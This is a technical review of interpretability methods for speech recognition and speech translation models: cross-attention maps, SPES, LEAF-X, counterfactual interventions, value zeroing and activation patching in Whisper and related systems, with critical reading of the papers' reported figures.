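A speech-to-text model with a decoder produces something that looks like an attribution map. For each token it generates, it computes cross-attention weights, which set how much it draws on each moment of the encoded audio. For "step" in the two-second example, these are 50 numbers that add up to 1. The model computes them during transcription, without extra runs, whereas SPES has to run the model 20,000 times. But the weights describe a single operation in the middle of the model, after the encoder has reorganised the sound and before later layers process the result.

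### What the weights multiply

The decoder represents the token it is about to write as a vector, and a learned matrix turns this vector into a query q. Two other matrices turn the encoded audio at each moment t into a key kₜ and a value vₜ. The weight of moment t is

aₜ = exp(q·kₜ / √d) / Σₛ exp(q·kₛ / √d)

where d is the number of entries in a key and s runs over all moments. If q·k / √d comes to 2, 1 and 0 for three moments, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The decoder then receives the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight.

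A large weight doesn't guarantee a large contribution. A moment with a weight of 0.8 and a value vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.08, while one with a weight of 0.2 and a value vector of length 2 adds one of length 0.4. The weights also always add up to 1, so an attention map shows weight on the audio even for a word that the model could have predicted from the text alone.

A model computes attention weights many times per token, because each decoder layer has several attention heads, each with its own matrices. The medium-sized Whisper has 24 decoder layers with 16 heads each, so it produces 384 sets of weights per token. Anyone who wants a single map has to average these sets or choose among them.

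### Timestamps and live translation

Engineers use these attention weights mainly to find out when each word occurs. Yeh, Meng and Tang (2025), in *Whisper Has an Internal Word Aligner*, looked for heads in Whisper whose weights move through the recording in step with the words. For each recording, they picked the head that best matched the true word boundaries. In a TIMIT sample, the best head was one of the same 20 for 72% of recordings, which suggests that most of Whisper's 384 heads are of little use for timing.

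When the true boundaries are unknown, researchers have to identify good heads from the pattern of their attention weights. Yeh and colleagues keep the ten heads whose weights are most concentrated, both across the recording for each token and across the tokens for each moment. They also feed Whisper its own transcript letter by letter, which makes the attention maps finer. On TIMIT, with a tolerance of 50 milliseconds, their method reached an F1 score of 80.7 (F1 penalises both missed and false boundaries). Averaging all heads in the upper half of the decoder scored 64.0, gradients scored 63.2, and a conventional forced aligner scored 91.0.

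These timings are good, but Yeh and colleagues select heads for plausibility, keeping those whose maps look like an alignment. Their filter would discard a head with a messy map even if that head did more to determine the word. The result shows that some heads track the position of each word, but not that Whisper's choice of word depends on those heads.

Live translation uses the weights while the speaker is still talking. The program has to decide whether it has heard enough to commit to the next word. Papi and Bentivogli (2026), in *DOA*, find the moment aₜ with the highest weight for each new token t, and write the token only if

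aₜ < S − f

where S is the number of audio positions received so far and f is a safety margin. With 100 positions and a margin of 10, a token that draws mostly on position 85 goes out, and one that draws mostly on position 95 has to wait for more sound. *AlignAtt4LLM* (2026) describes an earlier policy of this kind, AlignAtt, as the recognised state of the art. Tăsădan, Tomanová and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-Based Adaptive Policies for Simultaneous Speech-to-Text Translation*, report gains of up to 4.0 BLEU over other policies, with almost a second less delay.

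Papi and Bentivogli extended the idea to speech language models, which have no separate cross-attention. These models put audio and text into one sequence, and Papi and Bentivogli used the attention from text to audio. The method worked on two models without retraining, and the translations were nearly as good as when a model receives the whole recording first. But the choice of weights mattered: six of the layers failed completely when used alone, with delays close to a second longer or more, while the average over all layers and heads did well.

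A live translation system needs only a rough position, though. Its policy makes the right decision as long as the highest weight falls on the correct side of the margin, even if the weights miss half of the evidence for the word.

### The dispute over attention in text

Researchers working on text had already argued for years about whether attention explains anything. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained classifiers that read a text in both directions and then combined the words using attention weights. They reasoned that if the weights explained the decision, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the answer.

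Jain and Wallace found that attention weights did not reliably agree with gradients, and that different weights could produce the same prediction. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and gradients was only about 0.37, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. In one negative review, the word "waste" had a high weight. Another set of weights highlighted "was" instead and left the classifier's score at 0.01, so someone shown those weights would have drawn a different conclusion about the same decision.

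Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but rejected the evidence from swapping attention weights. They argued that a trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned jointly with the rest of the model, so weights inserted by hand do not belong to any real model. They also argued that attention offers one possible explanation, so the existence of others does not refute it.

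Their experiments gave mixed evidence. Forcing all attention weights to be equal lowered the F1 score only from 0.902 to 0.879 on film reviews and from 0.964 to 0.960 on news articles, so these classifiers hardly needed attention. But when they gave the learned weights to a simpler network that processed each word separately, it scored 0.905 on the reviews, compared with 0.863 with equal weights. It scored 0.700 with weights from a model they had trained to make similar predictions while attending to different words. The learned weights therefore contain information about which words matter.

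*Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019) tested attention weights by erasing vectors inside the model and found them to be noisy predictors of importance, even for the attention layer's own inputs. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, questioned why anyone would use attention to explain a model's output. Gradients and similar methods follow the whole calculation from input to output, while attention covers only one point in it. They considered it a weak argument that attention needs little computation, because a gradient takes only one additional backward pass.

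The objection that a model can do without attention has little force for speech. Bastings and Filippova mention that a translation model, unlike a text classifier, gets much worse when its attention weights are made equal. A speech recogniser with a decoder should also get much worse, because the decoder has access to the recording only through cross-attention, and equal weights would hide the decoder's position in the sentence.

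The objection that attention covers only one point in the calculation is valid, and Jain and Wallace found some evidence for it. When they replaced the encoder with one that processed each word separately, so that each vector contained only its own word, the correlation between attention weights and gradients on film reviews rose from about 0.37 to 0.65.

### French plurals and context mixing

*Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues, 2023) uses French homophones to observe context mixing in a speech encoder. For example, "livre" (book) and "livres" (books) sound identical. To transcribe "Elle a perdu les livres" ("She lost the books") correctly, a recogniser must use another word, here the plural article "les", to determine that "livres" needs an "s". Researchers therefore know in advance where the evidence must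 be, which is rare in this field.

They collected 1,000 such recordings from Common Voice, all of which their five models transcribed correctly at the ambiguous word and the word that settles it. Three of the models were versions of Whisper. The other two, from the wav2vec 2.0 family, have only an encoder and read the text directly off its output. Mohebbi and colleagues measured how much "les" contributes to the vector for "livres" in each layer, in three ways:

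- Raw attention is the average weight over all heads.
- Attention norm multiplies each weight by the transformed value vector and takes the length of the result, so that a large weight on a short vector counts for little.
- Value zeroing sets the value vectors of "les" to zero within a layer and measures how far the output vector for "livres" turns away from its original direction.

In the encoder-only models, attention norm and value zeroing showed a clear contribution from "les" in the middle layers, but not in untrained copies of the models. Those middle layers were also where small classifiers could most easily tell from the vector for "livres" whether the word was singular or plural. A map that highlighted only the position of "livres" would therefore not show that its vector also contains information from "les".

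Whisper's encoder, by contrast, passed little information from "les" to "livres", except slightly in a few late layers. The decoder instead got the plural from the "les" it had already transcribed. When Mohebbi and colleagues silenced "les" in the recording, Whisper's confidence in "livres" hardly changed, but it dropped sharply when they left the sound intact and replaced the transcribed "les" with an unknown token. Doing both lowered confidence about as much as replacing the token alone, so the sound of "les" was not a backup source for the plural. For the encoder-only models, silencing "les" was enough to cause a large drop.

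Even accurate cross-attention cannot show where Whisper's "s" comes from, because the information never passes through cross-attention. This limitation is separate from context mixing.

Raw attention failed the test in both kinds of model. Its scores were nearly uniform, and Mohebbi and colleagues conclude that their results "discredit" it as a measure of how information mixes. That conclusion is fair for the average they used but applies less to single heads, since Yeh and colleagues found that a few heads in Whisper can be informative while most are not. Mohebbi and colleagues also tested only one grammatical dependency. Whisper's encoder may pass along little about plurals and still mix neighbouring sounds heavily.

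### Comparing attention with SPES

Papi and colleagues were the first to compare cross-attention systematically with an attribution method on speech-to-text models. They used the English recogniser with 125 million parameters and the two larger English and Italian models on which they had run SPES. For each token they computed two reference maps. The first is the SPES map of the spectrogram, reduced to one score per encoded time step by taking the highest value. They computed the second by applying the same procedure to the encoder's output, after any mixing inside the encoder, and setting whole vectors to zero at random.

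They then calculated the Pearson correlation between attention and each map across all tokens and moments of each recording, and averaged it over the test set. The table gives the results for attention averaged over all heads and layers. Where there are two numbers, they are for the 474- and 878-million-parameter models.

| Task | Correlation with the input map | Correlation with the encoder-output map |
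|---|---|---|
| English recognition, smallest model | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| English recognition | 0.63 / 0.62 | 0.71 / 0.72 |
| English to Italian | 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.66 / 0.68 |
| Italian recognition | 0.54 / 0.54 | 0.59 / 0.57 |
| Italian to English | 0.49 / 0.49 | 0.52 / 0.63 |

(The last figures in the two Italian rows may have changed places. For Italian recognition, 0.57 is below the 0.62 that one layer reached alone, and for Italian to English, 0.63 is far above the best single layer's 0.55.)

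Single attention heads were poor explanations. In the smallest model, their correlations with the input map ranged from about zero to 0.52, while averaging the eight heads of the last layer gave a correlation of 0.59. Later layers correlated most strongly with the SPES maps, and the first layers were almost unrelated to them, with a correlation of 0.11 for that model's first layer.

Averaging thus gives a closer match to SPES, whereas Yeh and colleagues got better timing from selected heads. With ordinary tokens, the best single head scored 76.0 on TIMIT, compared with 64.0 for the average of the upper layers. The models differ, so the contrast is only suggestive. But it is plausible that the sound also affects a word through heads that don't mark its position sharply.

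### Is 0.5 half an explanation?

Papi and colleagues conclude that cross-attention captures about 50% of the input's relevance and 52% to 75% of the relevance at the encoder's output, hence the "half explanation" in their title. But these figures are correlations, not percentages of relevance. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one set of scores that a straight-line fit to the other can account for. That share is 25% for a correlation of 0.5, 24% to 40% for the input's full range of 0.49 to 0.63, and 27% to 57% for the encoder's output.

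Even the squared correlation doesn't measure how much of the explanation is missing. Suppose SPES marks the last two of five moments as equally important for "step". If attention marks only one of those two, the correlation is 0.61. If it marks both and one irrelevant moment, the correlation is 0.67. The correlations are nearly the same, although attention misses half of the relevant moments in the first case and none in the second.

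The reference, SPES, is also an attribution method and makes errors, which Papi and colleagues acknowledge by calling it a "silver reference". If SPES correlated at 0.8 with the true contributions, a perfect map would score 0.8 at best. The paper justifies using SPES by its deletion scores, which are above 90 for recognition, but those scores are for full maps that include every frequency. The correlations use maps reduced to time, and on development recordings, just switching the reduction from averaging to taking the maximum raised the correlation from 0.46 to 0.57.

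That is about as large as the effect they attribute to context mixing, a correlation between 0.03 and 0.18 higher for the encoder's output than for the input. Mixing probably plays a part, but the encoder-output map is also easier to estimate. Both maps use 20,000 maskings, and a short recording has only a few dozen encoded vectors, compared with a thousand or more input patches, so the encoder-output map should contain less random error. It also has no frequency axis to remove. Both differences would raise the correlation even if the encoder did no mixing.

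A correlation of 0.6 could also be easier to reach than it seems. In recognition, the relevant sound moves forward through the recording as the text grows, so any map that does the same will correlate with SPES to some extent. Papi and colleagues do not report how well word timings from a forced aligner correlate with SPES. If timings alone reached 0.6, an auditor would learn little from attention beyond where each word was in the recording. Translation can change the order of words, and it gave lower correlations for the same source language. This is consistent with timing explaining much of the correlation, but does not prove it.

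### Deletion at equal resolution

The deletion test avoids some of these problems because it compares each map with the model's behaviour. On the smallest model, attention scored 41.2 (higher is better), 11.7 points below the 52.9 scored by the SPES map when reduced to time. The full SPES map scored 91.3, but that score is not fairly comparable with attention's because the two maps differ in resolution.

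Silencing each recording from beginning to end, without using the model, would give a rough baseline for both scores. Each 5% step would remove about 5% of the words, so the WER would rise in an almost straight line from the model's usual 9.5 to 100. The area under that line is about 55. The time-only SPES map scores close to this, and attention scores well below it. If this estimate is right, the moments with the most attention were on average less important to the transcript than moments taken in order.

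A plausible reason is that attention heads often put much of their weight on a few fixed positions, such as the beginning or end of the input, whatever the token. Papi and colleagues adjusted for such positions before they computed the correlations. If pauses or edges still ranked high in the deletion test, removing them would do little harm. A random ranking of moments would show whether the estimate holds, but they don't report one.

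Papi and colleagues advise against using cross-attention as an explanation on its own, but recommend it as an additional clue that takes little compute. The deletion scores support that advice better than the correlations do.

### Reweighting attention with LEAF-X

Ranjan and colleagues try to improve attention as an explanation instead of replacing it. Their method, LEAF-X (Listening with Entropy-guided Attention for Faithful eXplainability), gives each token a score for every audio frame, using four steps in its full version.

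The program first adjusts each attention weight for its influence on the token. It multiplies the weight by the size of the gradient of the token's log-probability with respect to that weight, then rescales the results to add up to 1. A weight that could change without affecting the token ends up close to zero. Because the program ignores the gradient's sign, a frame that makes the token less likely can score as high as one that makes it more likely.

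Next, the program decides how much to trust each head. It computes the entropy H of the head's weights, which is low if they are concentrated and high if they are spread out, and gives the head the weight

w = (1 − H / log T)^(1/τ)

where T is the number of frames and τ is an adjustable setting, usually 1. With four frames, a head that puts everything on one frame gets w = 1, a head split evenly between two frames gets 0.5, and a head spread over all four gets 0. The program averages the heads of each layer with these weights. This assumes that focused heads matter more, which is often reasonable, but a head that always stares at the opening silence is focused too.

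The third step, attention rollout, combines the layers by treating attention weights as shares, multiplying them along each path through the network and adding the results. Suppose a vector takes 70% from vector B and 30% from vector C, while B took 80% from a certain sound and C took 10%. The sound's share is then 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.59. In an encoder, rollout could in principle undo some of the context mixing, but it ignores the lengths of the value vectors and everything the network does between attention layers.

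For Whisper, however, LEAF-X starts from the decoder's cross-attention and converts each encoder position directly into a time in the recording. It therefore treats each encoder vector as if it contained only the sound from that time. It is also unclear how the rollout works here. Every decoder layer reads the same encoder output, so the cross-attention maps do not form a chain to multiply. Ranjan and colleagues permit any "equivalent attention-flow approximation", which leaves much of the decision to whoever implements the method.

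Finally, the program bypasses the cross-attention of one layer at a time and records how much the token's loss (its negative log-probability) increases. If the changes for three layers are +0.6, +0.2 and −0.1, their attention maps get weights of 0.75, 0.25 and 0 in the final average. This step can add one model run per layer for every token, so users may switch it off.

### LEAF-X against seven other methods

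Ranjan and colleagues tested LEAF-X on Whisper-large-v3 with audiobook recordings and on Canary-Qwen-2.5B with TED talks. Canary-Qwen has no separate cross-attention, so LEAF-X uses the attention from text to audio, as in live translation. In the table, the first number in each cell is for Whisper and the second is for Canary-Qwen. Lower scores are better for deletion and infidelity, and higher scores are better for overlap with word timings and for stability.

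| Method | Deletion | Infidelity | Overlap | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.72 / 0.75 | 0.65 / 0.68 | 0.55 / 0.52 | 0.60 / 0.58 |
| SHAP | 0.68 / 0.70 | 0.63 / 0.65 | 0.58 / 0.55 | 0.62 / 0.60 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.65 / 0.68 | 0.60 / 0.63 | 0.60 / 0.57 | 0.63 / 0.62 |
| Blanking stretches of time | 0.60 / 0.63 | 0.58 / 0.60 | 0.62 / 0.60 | 0.65 / 0.64 |
| Raw attention | 0.58 / 0.61 | 0.56 / 0.58 | 0.63 / 0.62 | 0.66 / 0.65 |
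| Transformer attribution | 0.53 / 0.55 | 0.52 / 0.54 | 0.66 / 0.65 | 0.69 / 0.67 |
| "SaCo" | 0.51 / 0.52 | 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.73 / 0.70 | 0.72 / 0.68 |
| LEAF-X | 0.45 / 0.48 | 0.45 / 0.47 | 0.72 / 0.70 | 0.78 / 0.76 |

(Transformer attribution passes relevance backward through the attention layers, much as LRP does.)

LEAF-X has the best deletion, infidelity and stability scores on both models. The methods rank in the same order on infidelity as on deletion, which supports reading the deletion column as the confidence that remains after deletion.

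The scale is less clear. Ranjan and colleagues state that they applied min-max normalisation across all compared methods, which means subtracting the lowest value and dividing by the range. The lowest and highest scores in each column should then be exactly 0 and 1, but the table contains neither value. The minimum and maximum must come from somewhere else, perhaps from individual recordings. Without knowing them, readers cannot tell whether the step from 0.51 to 0.45 is a large or small change in probability.

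This also makes the percentages in the abstract hard to interpret. The 35% to 39% improvement in sparsity, meaning that more of the total score falls on the top frames, matches the gain over integrated gradients (from 0.52 to 0.70 on Whisper and from 0.49 to 0.68 on Canary-Qwen). The gain over the best competitor is only 0.02 on Whisper and 0.01 on Canary-Qwen. The abstract gives no baseline for its 32% improvement in faithfulness. LEAF-X's deletion score is 12% lower than the runner-up's on Whisper and 8% lower on Canary-Qwen. These differences, 0.06 and 0.04 in absolute terms, are about the size of the variation between runs that Ranjan and colleagues estimate.

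Ranjan and colleagues describe the runner-up, SaCo, as a method that weights attention rollout by gradients. But the paper they cite for it, *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2024), introduces SaCo as a test of explanations. The test removes groups of pixels separately and checks whether removing the higher-scored groups has a larger effect. SaCo produces no maps, so readers cannot know which method LEAF-X narrowly beat.

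LEAF-X had a deletion score of 0.45 on Whisper. Removing one step at a time raised the score to 0.57 (entropy weighting), 0.54 (rollout), 0.50 (gradients) and 0.48 (layer ablation). Only the first two increases clearly exceed the variation between runs. Oddly, LEAF-X without entropy weighting scores almost the same as raw attention (0.58), though it keeps the other three steps. Rolling out only the last half of the layers gave 0.47, close to the full result, which fits Papi and colleagues' finding that the later layers resemble SPES most.

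Changing τ made little difference, with scores between 0.45 and 0.49. Ranjan and colleagues say these values "follow the trend of the main component ablation", so they may not be independent measurements.

### Do the two papers conflict?

Papi and colleagues advise against relying on attention, while Ranjan and colleagues build an explanation method, LEAF-X, on it. These positions don't necessarily conflict, because the two groups tested different things. Papi and colleagues examined plain averages of the attention weights. LEAF-X multiplies the weights by gradients and reweights the layers by ablation, so its scores depend on much more than attention, including the measured effect of changing the model.

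Work on other kinds of data also suggests that such additions help. Wu, Kang and colleagues found that using gradients and combining several layers made attention-based maps of images markedly more faithful. Huang and Chan describe the same pattern for gradient-weighted attention in text models. But gradients do not always score higher than plain attention. In *ICE* (2026), a comparison on text models, gradients scored well above attention on its measure of faithfulness for one model in French (73.4% against 59.6%), while attention scored slightly higher for another in German (82.7% against 80.4%).

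Raw attention did better than LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients in the tests by Ranjan and colleagues, but worse than time-only SPES in the test by Papi and colleagues. These results are also compatible, since SPES may be better than the general-purpose methods. Ranjan and colleagues did not test SPES, so whether LEAF-X would do better than it is still unknown.

The two deletion tests also differ in that one tracks single tokens and the other whole sentences, and Ranjan and colleagues regard theirs only as a proxy. To find out which method is better, someone would have to run LEAF-X, time-only SPES and a random ranking on the same recogniser, remove the same number of frames for each, and publish the unnormalised word error rates.

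## Does the output come from the sound or from the model's expectations about text?

An attribution map of a recording can look much the same whether the model relied on the sound completely or barely at all to output a word. An auditor who sees a bright patch where "step" is spoken will assume the model needed that sound, but can only find out by removing it and checking whether the model still outputs "step".

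Sailor, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Local Acoustic Contribution in Speech LLMs via Word-Span Counterfactual Interventions*, did this with six recognisers on audiobooks, TED talks and meetings. They located a word with a forced aligner, silenced it, kept the preceding words of the reference transcript fixed, and computed

contribution = (1/K) × Σₖ [ log p(token k | earlier tokens, recording) − log p(token k | earlier tokens, edited recording) ]

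where K is the number of tokens in the word. They call a contribution low if silencing the word makes its tokens, on average, no more than twice as unlikely. Among single words that the recognisers had transcribed correctly, between 33% and 49% had a low contribution, depending on the system.

The recognisers then transcribed the edited recordings freely. Of the fifth of words with the lowest contributions, 76% to 83% still appeared in the transcript, compared with about 1% of the highest fifth. The score therefore predicts whether a recogniser will still write a word that is missing from the audio.

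Sailor and colleagues don't conclude that the low-contribution words came from text alone. Speakers shape their mouths for a sound before they reach it, so neighbouring words contain traces of the silenced one, and an aligner's boundaries are never exact. Averaging over tokens also lowers some scores. Suppose silencing a three-token word makes its first token four times less likely, but the model can complete the word from that token, so the probabilities of the other two don't change. The geometric mean of the three factors is 1.6, and the word counts as weakly dependent on its sound although its probability fell by three quarters.

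### Recognisers with a language model inside

*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) sorts recognisers into three generations. The version of wav2vec 2.0 in that study turns audio frames into letters without a language model. Whisper's decoder learns a language model from the transcripts in its training data. Newer systems such as Canary-Qwen and Qwen3-ASR build on a large language model, which has much stronger expectations about text.

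A model's expectations about text can override the sound in difficult recordings, according to *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (Kuang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). The model may then translate speech it should transcribe, carry out a spoken instruction instead of writing it down, repeat itself or leave out long passages.

The newer systems don't consistently depend less on the sound of each word. The share of correct words with a low contribution was 36.4% for Whisper, 33.8% for Qwen3-ASR and 43.7% for Granite Speech, another recogniser built on a large language model. Granite also had the lowest WER of the six systems. Across all systems and collections, the rank correlation between the share of low-contribution words and WER was 0.03, so an auditor can't infer that share from a system's accuracy.

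Sound and text are also harder to separate inside models that both take and produce speech. *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (2026) found that the first layers of the models it examined represented spoken input as speech, but that the representation was closer to text from about the second layer to the twenty-fifth. In the middle layers of such a network, sound and text may therefore no longer be distinct enough to be credited separately.

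### What SPES found about earlier words

SPES makes a second map for each token by hiding some of the tokens before it. Fucci and colleagues found that the token just before the one being explained had the highest average score. The marker that starts every sentence had the second highest, and the tokens in between scored significantly lower than either.

The high score of the latest token makes sense, since "next" is probably the best single clue to "step". The start marker's high score is harder to explain, because the marker is identical in every sentence and so can't help distinguish "step" from "stop". Fucci and colleagues connect this score to "attention sinks", the known tendency of language models to direct a lot of attention to the first position whatever it contains. Hiding the marker probably disturbs the whole calculation, in which case its score is weak evidence about the particular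 word.

The exceptions are more informative. For every token that occurred more than 100 times, Fucci and colleagues counted how often the highest score went to a token in between:

| Token | How often a token in between scored highest | Most frequent such tokens |
|---|---|---|
| ")" in German | 87.6% | "(" |
| ")" in English | 40.5% | "(" |
| "zu" in German | 29.3% | "um", an earlier "zu" |
| "?" in English | 29.1% | "What", "what" |
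| "an" in German | 25.1% | "sich", "fängt" |

German uses "um … zu" where English has "to", as in "um Menschen aus ihren Stühlen zu holen" ("to get people out of their chairs"). These pairs all make grammatical sense, but for about 70% of the question marks and the "zu"s, the highest score went to the latest token or the start marker. Counting which words occur together in German or English text would also turn up these pairs, so they make the maps plausible but don't show that the model relied on them. The deletion test can't show this either, because it removes only audio. Replacing "what" with another word and measuring the probability of the question mark would help test whether the model relied on "what".

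Fucci and colleagues used kurtosis to measure how concentrated the audio maps were. Kurtosis is high when a few cells score far above the rest. Full words had the most concentrated maps, while punctuation and the end marker had the most scattered, like the map for "years". They conclude that SPES can show whether a token comes from the speech or from the text.

That is convincing for brackets, which nobody pronounces. It is less convincing for question marks, because "You're coming?" and "You're coming." differ only in intonation when spoken, and a rise in pitch spread over several words could also produce a scattered map. Kurtosis also stays the same if every score in a map is multiplied by a hundred, so it can't show how much the sound mattered.

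### Putting sound and text on one scale

Comparing the brightness of the two SPES maps doesn't answer this question either, because the rescaling removes the sizes of the effects. The raw scores wouldn't help much, because a patch is one of thousands, a token is one of a few dozen at most, and SPES hides patches and tokens at different rates.

A fairer comparison would treat the whole recording as one piece and all the earlier words as another, and run the model with each combination. For "step", with invented probabilities:

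| Available to the model | Probability of "step" |
|---|---|
| Sound and earlier words | 0.95 |
| Sound only | 0.90 |
| Earlier words only | 0.60 |
| Neither | 0.01 |

Removing the words causes a drop of 0.05, and removing the sound causes a drop of 0.35. These add up to less than half of the 0.94 that the two contribute together, because each can partly stand in for the other. The Shapley value averages over both orders of removal and gives 0.62 to the sound and 0.32 to the words, which add up to 0.94. This takes only four runs per token. An auditor could use the result to decide whether the audio map is worth reading, though it wouldn't show where in the recording the evidence lies.

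Removing the sound still requires choosing what to use in its place. Using zeros, for example, gave very different estimates of the internal language model than using the encoder's average output.

### Translators that transcribe first

Some speech translators built on large language models use chain-of-thought translation, which means they write a transcript first and then the translation, with the recording still available. A cascade, by contrast, discards the recording once it has the transcript. Researchers hope that a model with access to both the recording and the transcript can correct transcription errors from the sound and take account of stress and intonation.

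Romero-Díaz, Gállego and colleagues (2025), in *Listening or Reading?*, tested this hope. They extended a text translator with 7 billion parameters to accept English speech, which it receives as a sequence of 25 units per second, each one of 500 types. To see what the translation drew on, they used value zeroing, the method that Mohebbi and colleagues had applied to French plurals. The effect of position j on position i is how far i's output vector turns without j's value vector:

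cᵢⱼ = 1 − cos(xᵢ, xᵢ without j)

The scores for each i are then rescaled to add up to 1. If zeroing three positions gives distances of 0.02, 0.06 and 0.12, their shares are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Romero-Díaz and colleagues added up the shares separately for speech, transcript and earlier translation, then averaged each total over the output tokens.

Speech received 0.023 on average across the layers. Nearly all the rest went to the transcript and the words of the translation already there.

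Such a low share doesn't by itself prove that the model ignored the recording. One speech unit covers 40 milliseconds, and its neighbours carry much the same information. Zeroing a single unit may therefore change almost nothing, even if zeroing all of them would change a lot. Words in the transcript aren't duplicated by their neighbours in this way. Value zeroing also measures only one layer at a time. The model had access to the recording when it wrote the transcript, so the vectors at the transcript's positions may contain information about the voice, which the method would credit to the transcript.

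Two tests of the model's behaviour therefore matter more than the shares. In one, Romero-Díaz and colleagues replaced part of the transcript with fluent but unrelated words, so that "The crust is about 70 km thick" became "The sun shines about 70 km thick". A model that used the recording should have recovered some of the meaning. But as they replaced more of the words, up to 30%, the model's translations got worse at almost the same rate as the cascade's. This confirms the attribution result for the basic model.

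The other test used pairs of utterances with the same words but different emphasis, which need different translations. The score is the percentage of pairs in which both translations fit their own utterance better than the other one. The table also includes two models with modified training:

| Training | Speech share | Emphasis score, cascade | Emphasis score, with recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.023 | 15.33 | 16.62 |
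| 75% of the translation examples without a transcript | 0.035 | 15.37 | 16.67 |
| 25% of the examples with a corrupted transcript | 0.051 | 15.42 | 17.65 |

(A cascade can score above zero without any access to emphasis, probably because ties earn half credit.)

Having the recording helps a little in every row, but the share of attribution that goes to speech is a poor guide to how much it helps. That share is 50% larger in the second row than in the first, yet the gain over the cascade is 1.3 points in both. In the last row speech still gets only about 5%, yet that model's translations hardly got worse when 30% of the transcript was wrong. Speech can evidently have a large effect on the output even when its share of the attribution is small.

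However, that model was trained on the same kind of corruption used in the test. It may handle real recognition errors less well, which usually sound like the right word. The low emphasis scores may also have a cause outside the language model, since 500 unit types probably preserve little intonation.

### Models that also receive video

Cascone, Fraenza and colleagues (2026), in *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words*, traced the words of video captions to their sources. Their method, MALT (Multimodal Attribution via Logit Tracing), works backward from a word's logit, much like LRP, and splits it into a sum:

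logit = video + audio + prompt + earlier text + remaining terms

The contributions can be negative, and the remaining terms include fixed parts of the network that don't belong to any input. Cascone and colleagues applied MALT to nine models that described 300 videos, and video contributed more than audio in all nine. In the smallest model, Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, audio supplied 9% of the logit for words that describe a sound, such as "crying", while video supplied 26%. For words that name the source of the sound, such as "baby", audio supplied 5% and video 41%.

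They also swapped the soundtracks of 25 pairs of clips. When a clip shows one event and its soundtrack contains another, a word for the heard event should come from the audio, so the correct attribution is known in advance. In Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, words for the heard event received 5.90 logit units from audio and 0.00 from video, while words for the visible event received 0.19 from audio and 8.32 from video. Six of the nine models mentioned the heard event often enough to analyse, and in all six, audio contributed more than video to those words. This is better evidence of faithfulness than agreement with phonetics, because loudness alone could not produce this result.

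The results concern sounds such as barking dogs and sirens, and no one has shown that MALT works as well for transcribing speech. MALT also assigns credit to the position from which the model reads a value. If an earlier word of the caption passes on information from the soundtrack, MALT counts that information as text, a problem it shares with value zeroing.

In two of the study's models, replacing the soundtrack with silence made the original words more likely on average, so testing speech models with silence can mislead. Swapping in another real recording avoids this problem. Researchers could test a speech translator the same way, using two recordings of one sentence that differ only in emphasis.

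An audio language model may also hold useful information from the sound without using it in its answer. *Are Audio-Language Models Listening?* (Glazer, Aharon and Fetaya, 2026) tested this with multiple-choice questions about audio clips. In Qwen2-Audio, the researchers picked the 20 attention heads, out of 1,024, whose attention to the audio best predicted whether the answer was correct. These heads' combined score was higher on questions where replacing the audio with silence changed the answer. In the layers containing those heads, the researchers then measured the difference in the model's internal activations between the real clip and silence, and added a multiple of that difference to the final layer. Accuracy rose from 49.2% to 57.3%. The same procedure with randomly chosen heads raised accuracy by about 2 points.

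### "White lice" and "white rice"

Researchers can intervene on a model itself, for example by adding something to its activations, instead of changing its input. Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) did this with speech recognisers in *Beyond Transcription*. They used a speech synthesiser to make 700 sentences, each with an unexpected word that sounds similar to a more likely one, such as "white lice" instead of "white rice". Whisper wrote the expected word instead of the spoken one in 153 sentences, and Qwen2-Audio in 251.

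They then replaced the activations of one component at a time, such as the attention block of a single layer, with a mixture:

new activation = (1 − α) × original + α × activation for white noise

Adding noise restored the spoken word in 136 of Whisper's 153 errors and 176 of Qwen2-Audio's 251, although noise would be expected to make recognition worse. In those cases the model must still have contained enough information about the sound to write the correct word, but something outweighed it. A map of the recording can't show this. When the model writes "rice" for "lice", the map may mark the sound of "lice" as important, since the two words share most of their sounds, and lead the auditor to believe that the model confused the two sounds.

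Changes to the encoder alone restored 130 of Whisper's 153 words. Glazer and colleagues conclude that expectations about meaning arise partly in the encoder, which many researchers had assumed processed only sound. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker. They tried every component of the encoder and decoder, so each sentence had many chances to be corrected, and almost any disturbance may restore a word that the model nearly wrote anyway. Applying the same noise to the sentences that Whisper got right would show how often it turns a correct word into a wrong one. Disturbing the encoder also changes everything the decoder receives, so a restored word doesn't show that the expectation came from the encoder. For French plurals, Mohebbi and colleagues found that Whisper took the information from the words it had already written. Both findings can be true, since Whisper may process grammar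 and meaning differently.

Evidence from internal interventions is stronger when changing one small component has a large effect. Whisper sometimes repeats a phrase hundreds of times. Glazer and colleagues took 102 recordings that tend to cause this and replaced the cross-attention output in decoder layer 23 with activations from a normal recording, which stopped 76% of the loops. Changing just one of the decoder's 640 cross-attention heads, in layer 18, suppressed repetition by 78%. The same changes to self-attention had no measurable effect. An input map might show which sound set off a loop, but not which part of the network to repair.

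They also passed the output of earlier encoder layers straight to Whisper's decoder. For a recording that begins "Yes, I need repose", the decoder produced "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom" from the output of layer 26. The words "Yes, I need" come from the sound, and "to go to the bathroom" is a likely continuation in text.

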